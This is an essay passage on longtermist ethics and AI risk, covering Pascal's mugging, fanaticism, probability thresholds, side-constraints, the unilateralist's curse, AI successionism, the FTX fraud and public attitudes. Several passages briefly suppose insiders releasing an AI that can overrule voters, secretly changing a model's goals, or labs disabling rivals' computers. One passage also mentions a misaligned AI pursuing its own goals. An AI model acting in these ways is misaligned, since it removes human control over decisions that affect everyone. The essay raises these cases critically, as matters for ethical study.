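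The devil's rewards soon exceed anything in the debate about AI. If we start with the nets' 250,000 lives and multiply by ten at each trade, we pass 10^14 lives after nine trades, when the chance of success is still above 99%. But getting from the nets to the programme in steps of 0.1% takes about 11,500 trades, and each can add only about 0.17% more lives. Refusing such trades isn't obviously unreasonable. So the paradox is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of gambles, but it doesn't show that someone who prefers the nets is making a mistake.

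### The case for fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that we should accept fanaticism because the alternatives are worse. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of a donor with £1,500. The donor could buy mosquito nets, which would very likely save a life, or fund a project to run valuable lives on computers indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible but has the higher expected value. A fanatic would fund it if the possible gain were large enough.

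Wilkinson's first complaint about the alternatives is that they reject attractive trades. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which the trades look even better than the devil's. A machine has a 10% chance of starting, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, except that in 1% of the cases where it starts, a fault will limit it to 999. That is clearly an improvement. She keeps offering similar changes, each of which multiplies the usual number saved by ten and lowers the number saved when the fault occurs by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine usually saves 10^1,003 people if it starts, but nobody if the fault occurs. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory that says the 1,000 changes together aren't worth making has to reject at least one of them.

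Another complaint is that an upper limit on the total value of the world makes decisions depend on events that nobody can affect. The value of a new benefit would depend on how close the world already is to the limit, so a government choosing between the programme and the nets might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that people who avoid fanaticism must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or give absurd importance to tiny differences in probability. An example of inconsistent ranking is preferring a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people to saving one for certain, but reversing that preference when both numbers of people are a billion times larger. People who avoid fanaticism also often have to leave options unranked even though they already know how they would rank them if they learned more.

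Fanaticism has problems of its own. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of value if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. The game is therefore better than any prize it could yield, and you would give up whatever you won to play again, which makes little sense. Beckstead and Thomas show that every fanatical theory either allows gambles like this or violates an even more basic principle, that an option whose result is always at least as good as another's is at least as good overall.

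Rejecting fanaticism might not be enough to avoid it in practice. Suppose you are unsure which moral theory is right, apply expected utility theory to that uncertainty, and prefer an option whenever every theory you find credible ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas show that your preferences must then follow a weighted sum of the values those theories assign. If value is unbounded in even one of the theories, it is unbounded in the sum, so a 1% credence in the total view could make you a fanatic. They add that one could take this as a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

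### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) argues that we should do this however much is at stake. Nicholas Smith holds only that we are permitted to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, he thinks no decision requires infinite precision and the threshold can differ from one gamble to another. The entry objects that someone who is merely permitted to ignore small probabilities could still pay a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game without being irrational.

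Whether a probability falls below a threshold also depends on how we group outcomes. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so if we counted each order as a separate outcome, we would have to ignore every result of shuffling the pack. Similarly, the programme's 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction combines many ways of succeeding. If we divided it into a thousand equally likely ways, each would have a chance of 1 in 100 million. If we instead grouped the programme with nine others like it, the chance that one of them prevents extinction would be about 1 in 10,000. With a threshold of 1 in 50,000, the government would ignore each programme on its own but fund all ten as a group.

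Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the government would ignore the worst 0.01% and the best 0.01% of the probability. The programme's benefit would still count. Extinction through AI has a probability of 0.1% without the programme and 0.099% with it, so the rule removes the same amount from both and leaves the difference of 1 in 100,000 unchanged. The rule would exclude the programme only if we applied the threshold to the difference the government makes, rather than to what happens to humanity.

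Even the repaired rule ranks a single life with a probability just above the threshold at least as high as 10^80 lives with a probability just below it. It also doesn't fully avoid fanaticism. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no limit, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough good still beats any certain good. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either is fanatical in this way or leads to circular preferences, and that varying the threshold with the context doesn't help.

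### Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds

In 1777, the naturalist Buffon argued that we should treat any probability of 1 in 10,000 or less as zero (translated by Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010, in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He reasoned that a healthy 56-year-old man doesn't worry about dying today, though according to his mortality tables, the odds that a man of that age would survive the next 24 hours were 10,189 to 1. By this standard, the programme's chance of making a difference is ten times too small to count.

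Buffon had sent the idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who replied in 1762 that people who are already ill do fear death, so the principle seemed to lead to a threshold of 1 in 100,000. This is also the programme's figure. If Buffon's rule used this threshold, the government would ignore a $1 billion programme but have to consider one that cost $1.01 billion and reduced the risk by 1% more.

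The historian Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, agreed that people ignore such risks but attributed this to thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would feel easy if a public lottery were about to choose someone to die and one of the 10,000 tickets had our name on it. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 also comes from one man's fear for his own life. If everyone alive faced that chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 830,000.

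The mathematician Condorcet gave a lower figure. Daston (2007), in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment*, reports that in 1785 he set the acceptable probability that a conviction is correct at 144,767 in 144,768, which would let a court accept a 1 in 144,768 risk of convicting an innocent person. The programme's 1 in 100,000 is slightly larger, so his threshold would not exclude it. But Condorcet's figure is the risk of error that a just society may tolerate in a trial, and someone could tolerate that risk and still give it some weight. An old insurance treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, compares the two men's fractions and calls the choice arbitrary. That seems right, because neither argument gives a reason for a government to care about a chance of 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 150,000.

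### Limiting value or avoiding risk

An upper limit on value avoids fanaticism without ignoring any probability, but it can make people absurdly cautious. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would take you almost to the limit. A coin toss gives you those years if it lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. You could swap this for a toss that gives you 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Because the additional happy years would add almost no value, you might have to refuse the swap to avoid the extra second of misery.

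Limits on total value can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly terrible. If the past was as good as it seems, the world is already near the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to choose an action that helps a few people in the unlikely case that the past was terrible than one that helps everyone alive if it wasn't.

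Someone might instead accept that value has no limit but be averse to risk. Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people give more weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. One version replaces the probability p of a gain with p². If we apply this to the programme's own chance of success, its expected gain falls from a billion lives to

**(1/100,000)² × 10^14 = 10,000 lives**

The nets are then much better. But if we apply the same formula to humanity's chance of surviving AI, which rises from 99.9% to 99.901%, the gain is

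**(0.99901² − 0.999²) × 10^14 ≈ 2 billion lives**

Risk aversion now doubles the programme's value, because the programme reduces the chance of the worst outcome. So the government has to decide whether to avoid the risk of wasting its money or the risk of extinction. Avoiding extinction seems more important if the aim is to help people rather than to be the one who helped them. Buchak's formula doesn't rule out fanaticism either, since a large enough gain can still make up for any small probability, even when that probability is squared.

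Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always to choose the option with the highest expected value. This is convincing for ordinary risks, where gains and losses tend to even out, but less convincing for tiny chances of vast outcomes. Even a thousand independent gambles, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, would have a 99% chance of all failing.

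### When expected value stops being binding

*Expected Value Fanaticism*, a guest essay on a website about utilitarianism, lists a weaker rule, defended by Tarsney, among the possible responses. On his view, we must avoid an option only if another *stochastically dominates* it, meaning that the other has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Considered alone, neither the nets nor the programme dominates the other, because the nets are more likely to save at least 100,000 people and the programme is more likely to save at least a billion.

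The answer can change when we include our uncertainty about everything that neither option affects, such as life in other galaxies. Each option then slightly raises the chance that the total value of the world exceeds any given level. Suppose this background uncertainty is unrelated to the choice and follows a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve whose tails shrink more slowly than those of a normal distribution. The programme then dominates the nets if the background value is, on average, further from its central estimate than roughly

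**250,000 ÷ (1/100,000) = 25 billion lives**

If the programme's chance of success were only 1 in 10^20, the background would have to be uncertain by about 2.5 × 10^25 lives. So the rule requires following expected value when probabilities are moderately small but permits ignoring it when they are extremely small, which matches most people's intuitions fairly well.

The rule has several drawbacks. It allows Pascal to keep his wallet but doesn't require him to. It also makes our obligations depend on how uncertain we are about distant galaxies, which is similar to Wilkinson's complaint about ancient Egypt. And if that uncertainty followed a normal distribution, the programme wouldn't dominate.

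### Whether AI risk is such a case

People who dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging treat several different probabilities as one. The table compares these probabilities with the two historical thresholds, using the cautious estimate of AI risk, a 10% credence that other risks will soon almost vanish, and the earlier sceptic's 0.01% credence that humanity will fill the Milky Way.

| Event | Probability | Buffon | Condorcet |
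|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction this century | 1 in 1,000 | Counts | Counts |
| The programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts |
| The programme prevents it, and a million years on Earth follow | 1 in a million | Ignored | Ignored |
| The programme prevents it, and humanity fills the Milky Way | 1 in a billion | Ignored | Ignored |
| A $100 donation prevents it | 1 in a trillion | Ignored | Ignored |

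Catastrophe is therefore far more likely than the mugger keeping his promise. Even the cautious estimate of 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold. The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, which includes permanent disempowerment, was 5% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round. The chance that one donor makes the difference is tiny, as it is for many ordinary acts. *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on the EA Forum, argues that the case for working on AI safety isn't fundamentally different from the case for voting.

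Suppose that a single vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better government would be worth $1,000 to each of 100 million citizens. The vote has an expected value of $10,000 to the country, and few people would consider it fanatical to vote for that reason. Vaccination is an even clearer case. If a vaccine saves one recipient in 100,000, giving it to 100 million people will save about 1,000 lives, although each person is very unlikely to benefit.

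Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* makes a similar point about crossing the road. He guesses that failing to look both ways adds about an 8 in a million risk of an accident each time. Buffon would let us ignore a risk that small, but over 60 years of daily crossings it adds up to 16%.

AI safety is more like the election than the vaccine. Vaccine recipients benefit largely independently of one another, so the total benefit is predictable, whereas all safety work combined might still fail to prevent a catastrophe or turn out to have been unnecessary. But the chances add up across donors. If ten million people each gave $100, they would pay for the whole programme, and a rule that lets each of them ignore their own contribution would leave it unfunded. Adding up contributions doesn't strengthen the case for paying Pascal's mugger in the same way, because a million victims handing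 over their wallets wouldn't make him any more likely to be telling the truth.

The galaxy-wide part of the argument is harder to defend against the comparison. At the sceptic's credence, almost all of the programme's expected value comes from an outcome with a probability of 1 in a billion. Someone who finds this objectionable can exclude that outcome and rely on the Earth scenario.

If the government ignored every difference less likely than Condorcet's figure, it would also ignore the Earth scenario's million years. It would then have to decide by the people alive today and in the next few centuries, and on that basis the programme and the nets are much closer. This rule is harsh, though, and the programme does much better if the threshold is applied to humanity's prospects instead. Petra Kosonen likewise argues that longtermism can survive if small probabilities are discounted, according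 to an EA Forum *Summary* of her work.

### If infinite value is possible

Current cosmology doesn't rule out outcomes of infinite value, such as an endless number of happy lives. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so if both the programme and the nets had some chance of leading to such an outcome, their expected values would be the same. A fanatic could still compare their probabilities of leading to an infinite good, but then even a difference of 1 in 10^40 would matter more than the 4,000 to 1 ratio between the finite gains.

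Beckstead and Thomas note that this might not change our decisions much. A civilisation that survives and flourishes is probably in the best position to find an infinite good if one exists, so preventing extinction could be the right choice either way. It would still change our reasons. For instance, the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover how to make life infinitely good.

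Beckstead and Thomas also imagine a more distant future in which our descendants are almost certain that infinite value is impossible and could use their resources to build a utopia. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for an infinite good. Each failure would make them more confident that there was nothing to find, but would never give them enough reason to stop.

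## Deciding what the stakes permit, and who may decide

Someone can agree that the safety programme would do more good than the nets and still deny that the government ought to fund it. Most people don't think morality always requires the best outcome. You may take a holiday even though a charity could do more good with the money, and a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs. Philosophers call the freedom to take the holiday a *prerogative* and the ban on killing the patient a *side-constraint*.

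### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill think strong longtermism survives this distinction. In its deontic form, their thesis is that in the most important decisions people face today, one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Their argument has two premises:

1. When a great deal of value is at stake, there are no serious side-constraints and any prerogatives are comparatively minor, one ought to choose a near-best option.
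2. The most important decisions people face today are like this.

Two examples are meant to support the first premise. Kant notoriously held that you shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life, and most people object that he ignored how much was at stake. In wartime, people plausibly lose their usual freedom to buy luxuries or avoid danger. The second premise is most plausible when someone has already decided how much to give away, because moving a donation from malaria to AI safety then costs the donor nothing extra and violates nobody's rights.

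Greaves and MacAskill allow that some acts, such as saving your own child, may always be permissible, and that others, such as torture, may always be wrong. So their conclusion covers only cases where nothing that serious counts against the best option.

Mogensen objects that an outcome can be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. As Southan (2022) explains in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, Greaves and MacAskill rest part of their case on improving life for people in a future that will be large anyway. But because of the non-identity problem, those people couldn't complain that our inaction had made them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would excuse governments from acting on climate change, since most of its victims are not yet born. This reply is strong, but someone could accept a duty not to damage the climate while denying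 a duty to make a good future even better.

### Duties to people now alive

Governments owe more to their own citizens than to strangers, and perhaps more to the living than to the unborn. In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) argues that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save.

This doesn't necessarily favour the nets. If the United States funded the example programme, its 1-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk would save about 3,400 of the country's 340 million people in expectation. The nets would save 250,000 people, but almost all of them would be foreigners. US agencies typically value preventing one death at over $10 million, and at that price $1 billion of ordinary safety measures would save fewer than 100 Americans. A government that cared only about its living citizens should therefore fund the programme,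 if the estimate of the risk reduction is anywhere near right.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risks, and that longtermists should rely on it in politics because voters wouldn't accept large sacrifices for the distant future. Special duties count more clearly against projects that would help only people thousands of years from now.

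### Whether small claims add up

A bystander can stop a train before it hits an unconscious man, but this will make all the passengers late. Most people think she must stop it no matter how many passengers there are. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) uses this case to introduce the view that many weak claims can't always outweigh a strong one. She then argues that the view undermines the duty to choose long-term projects, and even the permission to choose them.

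Her main example is a philanthropist who can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients. He could instead fund AI security research that lowers a whole country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from 10 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But it gives each citizen only a 1-in-2-million chance of being saved, while the treatment would almost certainly save each patient.

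There are two ways to measure such claims. The *ex ante* approach considers how much each particular person's prospects improve. The *ex post* approach considers the people who would turn out to be harmed, even if nobody can say in advance who they are. Suppose $1 billion of nets protected 400 million people. Ex ante, each would gain a 1-in-1,600 chance of being saved, which is about 60 times the chance each person gains from the AI programme but still a small benefit. Ex post, about 250,000 people would die without the nets, and each has a claim of nearly full strength.

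The programme does badly on both measures. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, so the programme gives even the people who would die in it only a 1-in-100,000 chance of rescue. If claims that weak can't be added together, the nets take priority however many future people there are. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran similarly argues that *contractualism*, the theory that we must be able to justify our actions to each individual, is largely incompatible with longtermism.

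Greaves and MacAskill reply that this reasoning would also rule out some plausible duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, yet may have had a duty to fight. The same goes for voting or joining an important protest. They concede in a footnote that none of these examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, which is what makes Curran's case hard.

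The train passengers' claims are weak because being late is a minor harm, whereas the citizens' claims in the AI catastrophe are weak because death is unlikely. The philosopher Tomi Francis argues that protecting a huge population from an unlikely disaster should sometimes come before saving a few people from certain harm that is equally serious. He also accepts that serious harms can outweigh any number of trivial ones. So someone can stop the train and still fund the research, but doing both requires a more complicated theory than either simple approach.

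### How much morality can demand

If future people count as much as we do, they could seem to have a claim on nearly everything we own. According to Southan's summary, Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* notes that under some economic models without discounting, each generation should save 50% to 97.5% of its income.

The usual ways of limiting such demands were designed for global poverty and don't work well for the far future. One is to let people give their own interests extra weight, but Mogensen thinks this might require counting our own lives a hundred million times as heavily as future ones. Another is to require only a fair share, meaning what each person would have to do if everyone did their part. That makes the burden small in the case of poverty, but for the far future, full cooperation would also include later generations, who would then be more likely to preserve whatever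 we achieved. Assuming that everyone cooperates therefore makes our own contribution more valuable and the demand on us greater.

Greaves and MacAskill offer no solution. They say only that even if there is a fixed limit on how much sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. The example programme would cost each American about $3, so even a very low limit would permit it. A limit on sacrifice also doesn't determine how to divide a budget once someone has set its size.

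### Risking other people's lives

Building a dangerous AI might violate people's rights, whereas paying for safety research does not obviously do so. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the whole family in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but Häggström complains that AI executives have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

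We can't forbid every risk to others, since even crossing a street could conceivably lead to disaster. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction that someone would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström thinks current risks are well above anything acceptable. He also advises care with such thresholds, since even a 1-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. And if each new model carried a separate 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

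The argument from high stakes therefore does little to justify an executive in taking such a gamble. It applies only where there are no serious side-constraints, and a ban on exposing billions of people to a substantial risk of death looks like one. Greaves and MacAskill similarly deny that strong longtermism would justify the guillotine, even if the French Revolution had good long-term effects. They argue that rules against killing may be close to absolute, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good.

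An executive could answer that stopping also kills people, for example by delaying cures. But most non-utilitarian theories distinguish failing to save someone from exposing them to a new danger, and the argument was meant to work for people who hold those theories.

### When thousands of people contribute

Hardly anyone working on AI decides alone whether it will be safe. If a company's next model has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, releasing it causes 8.3 million expected deaths. It may seem natural to divide those deaths equally among the company's 1,000 engineers and hold each responsible for 8,300.

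Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why this method gives bad advice. In his example, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place on the platform. Dividing the credit equally gives you 25 lives for staying, which seems better than ten. But 100 people survive if you stay, and 110 survive if you leave. The better choice depends on the difference you make, not on your share of what the group achieves.

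The same reasoning can excuse too much. If any of the 1,000 engineers could easily be replaced, each can truthfully say that resigning wouldn't stop the release, even though together they make it possible. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. On this view, replaceability may lower the expected benefit of resigning, but it doesn't excuse the work. Shares of responsibility also don't have to add up to 100%, so the executive who orders a release isn't less responsible because the board approved it and the engineers carried it out.

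### Against imposing a plan on the future

People who expect superintelligence soon often worry that a few developers will have to make choices for everyone. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that a small group may have to act to stop others from destroying the world, but argues that it must make no other lasting decisions and should hand the future over to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had made their morality permanent, and that we have no better reason to preserve ours.

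Soares expects that committees would handle the crisis badly and does not propose a worldwide vote, though he would prefer a competent international effort if one existed. He is reassured that the alignment researchers he knows also want to avoid imposing their values. But the plan still relies on the good intentions of people nobody else chose, and on their willingness to give up enormous power. People who think preventing extreme suffering matters most may also object that a future left open to moral growth could still include torture.

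Good intentions don't solve the problem even if everyone has them. Suppose that ten laboratories could each take some drastic step, such as disabling their rivals' computers, and that it would in fact do harm. Each laboratory studies the question honestly and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the step would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

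**1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%**

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The most optimistic member of the group determines what happens, so the step becomes more likely as more laboratories gain the ability to take it. If the ten laboratories agreed to act only when at least six were in favour, the chance of making the mistake would fall to about 1 in 7,000.

Giving each laboratory a veto creates the opposite problem. If the step would do good, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 65%. Voting is better than either, but only if the laboratories' errors are fairly independent. Laboratories that hire people with similar training and beliefs may all make the same mistake.

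The curse affects people in the industry differently. An executive controls a model's release and usually profits from it, which is a reason to let outsiders check the risk estimate and stop the release if the risk is too high. An engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous model leaves the decision with others, and one who warns a regulator passes it to someone with authority. But an engineer who secretly publishes the model or changes its goals makes the decision for everyone.

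Legislators have more authority to impose rules, but only within their own country, and they answer to voters who may care little about the distant future. A citizen has much less influence, but even a small chance of affecting a national decision can be worth acting on.

None of this amounts to everyone's consent. Häggström points out that no large project could go ahead if each person could veto it, but that anything less isn't informed consent as doctors understand it. He would settle for democratic approval by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. That would be a great improvement, but voters in one country can't consent for the rest of the world, and future people can't vote.

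### Whether AI workers would accept human extinction

In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the moral views of people in AI companies are a danger. He claims that many of these people are total utilitarians or lean that way. Total utilitarianism gives no special weight to humans. If AIs can be conscious and get much more happiness than humans from the same resources, it implies that the resources should go to them, even if that leaves none for us.

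Hendrycks thinks these people might accept the risk of humans dying, not that they want it to happen. Suppose one plan keeps humans safe and has a 90% chance of leading to a universe full of happy AIs, while another leads to human extinction and has a 91% chance of the same result. A total utilitarian who was sure of these numbers would choose extinction. In a more realistic case, voters decide that humans must stay in control, and an employee who considers this a terrible waste releases an AI that can overrule them.

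His argument about the theory is largely correct, and the way longtermists define their terms sometimes obscures it. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, so a future with no biological people could count as humanity's survival. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks compares this to living in a terrarium, but 0.01% of the reachable universe would be two million galaxies. The worry is whether AIs or their designers would honour the agreement.

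His evidence about employees is much weaker. The researcher Andrew Critch estimates, from his own impressions rather than a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% accept it because they think AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages that connect leaders of AI companies, especially Anthropic, to effective altruism. Those connections show where ideas might have spread, but not what anyone would do if human survival were at stake. He grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

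Some people believe that AIs should replace us. Rich Sutton, who won a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we shouldn't resist it. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes an event for people who hold such views. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, but so did Samuel, so attendance doesn't show agreement.

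Others accept losing control without welcoming it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes someone at a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but thinks it would be much better than everyone dying. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that believing in a worthy successor may relieve the discomfort of working on something dangerous. This could explain why the belief spreads, but it isn't evidence for or against the belief.

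Members of the effective altruism movement discussed Hendrycks's article in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One commenter replied that the movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian might want humans to stay in charge because AIs may feel nothing or may suffer. Another noted that even someone who wants to create a happy superintelligence first has to solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned AI would pursue its own goals, which probably wouldn't include anyone's happiness. Utilitarians therefore have good reasons to protect humanity for now, but those reasons depend on facts that could change. If researchers became confident that certain AIs were safe and blissful, utilitarians would face Hendrycks's dilemma again.

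Commenters also complained that he rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners could have rejected impartiality between people for the same reason. His alternative, Eigenism, weights other people's well-being by how closely connected they are to you. One commenter cites a table in the Eigenism paper in which a family dog has about 75% as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

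Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the US government could block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats". Screening employees for their moral beliefs would be hard to do fairly, and would miss people who want money or power. Rules about who may release a dangerous system would protect against insiders with any of these motives.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the debate makes the wrong distinction. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by unrelated AIs but hope that we will merge with machines or upload our minds, and Torres counts this as wanting our species to end too. Altman's statements partly fit this description. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes him as saying that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them", but in 2017 he wrote that humans could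 either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or find a way to merge with it. Choosing to become something else is very different from being killed, but if hardly anyone stayed biological, people who refused might not find the choice entirely free.

### Whether large numbers excuse present harm

Torres's political complaint is that a tiny group has enormous power over everyone's future. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres writes that approximately all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want superintelligent AI to take over. Torres cites no survey, but the objection doesn't require everyone to agree, because a future that most people reject would lack legitimacy even if it contained more happiness.

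The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes longtermism as "billionaire politics" with a philosophical justification. It claims that longtermists would consider a peaceful civilisation that lasted hundreds of millions of years on Earth a catastrophe because it never reached the stars. This is a fair criticism of people who value resources linearly, since they would think such a civilisation fell far short of what was possible. It doesn't apply to longtermists who think value has an upper limit, or who argue mainly from a long future on Earth.

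Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make the most detailed case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They accept that future people matter but object to how longtermists reason about them. They argue that treating superintelligence as inevitable turns a political choice into a fixed assumption, and that probabilities from expert surveys look like measurements but are personal judgements. Multiplying these probabilities by huge populations seems neutral, they add, but it favours whatever is easy to count over dignity, justice and rights.

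They add that this focus suits AI companies, which can fund research on extinction and appear responsible while avoiding accountability for discrimination or the treatment of workers. They would instead assess how AI affects fundamental rights and give the communities it affects more influence. They also argue that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against existential threats, and suspect that longtermists neglect this route to catastrophe because it is hard to model.

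Longtermists can accept much of this. The concern about democracy is close to MacAskill's concern about permanent dictatorship. Greaves and MacAskill consider their cost-effectiveness numbers one of the weakest points in their case. They claim only that the available long-term benefits are larger than the near-term ones, not that the near-term ones are small. Concern about extinction isn't always convenient for companies, because rules that delay a dangerous release cost them money.

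The criticism about priorities is harder to answer. Under the argument from high stakes, rights only limit what we may do to people. They don't give a worker facing discrimination any special claim on the government's money, so funding to protect her could always go instead to safeguarding a large enough future. Loi and colleagues think basic rights should not be weighed this way at all. A government can partly avoid the conflict by funding both, but someone still has to decide how much each gets.

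### The FTX fraud

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly committed himself to effective altruism and planned to give away most of his wealth. The FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, had begun making large grants for longtermist causes, including AI safety. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024, finding that customers had lost $8 billion.

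In 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing, with some qualifications, to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 0.1%. At his trial, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he considered himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that view.

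The verdict established that Sam Bankman-Fried knowingly defrauded people, but the jury didn't have to decide why. He may have believed he was serving the long-term future, or he may mainly have wanted wealth and influence. In messages to a Vox journalist after FTX collapsed, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, but added that this wasn't all of it. He had just lost everything, which may have affected what he said. We can't tell how much longtermism contributed to the fraud.

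Whatever his motive, the example programme shows how the reasoning could tempt someone. If $1 billion saves a billion future lives in expectation, then stealing $1 billion for AI safety appears to justify almost any harm to the victims. Suppose that exposure would damage the field's reputation so badly that it led to the loss of 2 billion lives. The theft would still have a positive expected value if the chance of exposure were below one in three, and the thief, who is also the person estimating that chance, has a strong incentive to underestimate it.

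Longtermists had warned against using high stakes to justify wrongdoing before FTX failed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord wrote that high stakes must not make people feel licensed to do whatever it takes, and that one person acting without integrity could damage the whole cause. MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that calculations that seem to justify harming people for good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and he repeated the point after FTX collapsed.

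These warnings leave open how firm the rule is. If harming people is wrong only because it usually backfires, someone who feels sure he won't be caught may think the rule doesn't apply to him. A true side-constraint forbids the theft however unlikely he is to be caught. Greaves and MacAskill's argument is compatible with such constraints, but a strict utilitarian can treat them only as very reliable rules of thumb.

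### What the public thinks

Most people want to prevent human extinction, but they don't seem to think it would be far worse than any other disaster. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) with 2,507 people, drawn from the British and American public and from British students. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They said whether the difference was bigger between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who picks the second and third finds extinction uniquely bad, because it also destroys the future.

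The table gives approximate results from one of the studies, which had over a thousand participants.

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 23% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Humanity would otherwise have a very long and much better future | 77% |

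People apparently focus on the immediate deaths unless something directs their attention elsewhere. Fewer than a quarter agree with longtermists at first, but over three quarters do when the scenario guarantees a wonderful future. Neither side can easily claim the public's support from these results, which also don't show which answer is right.

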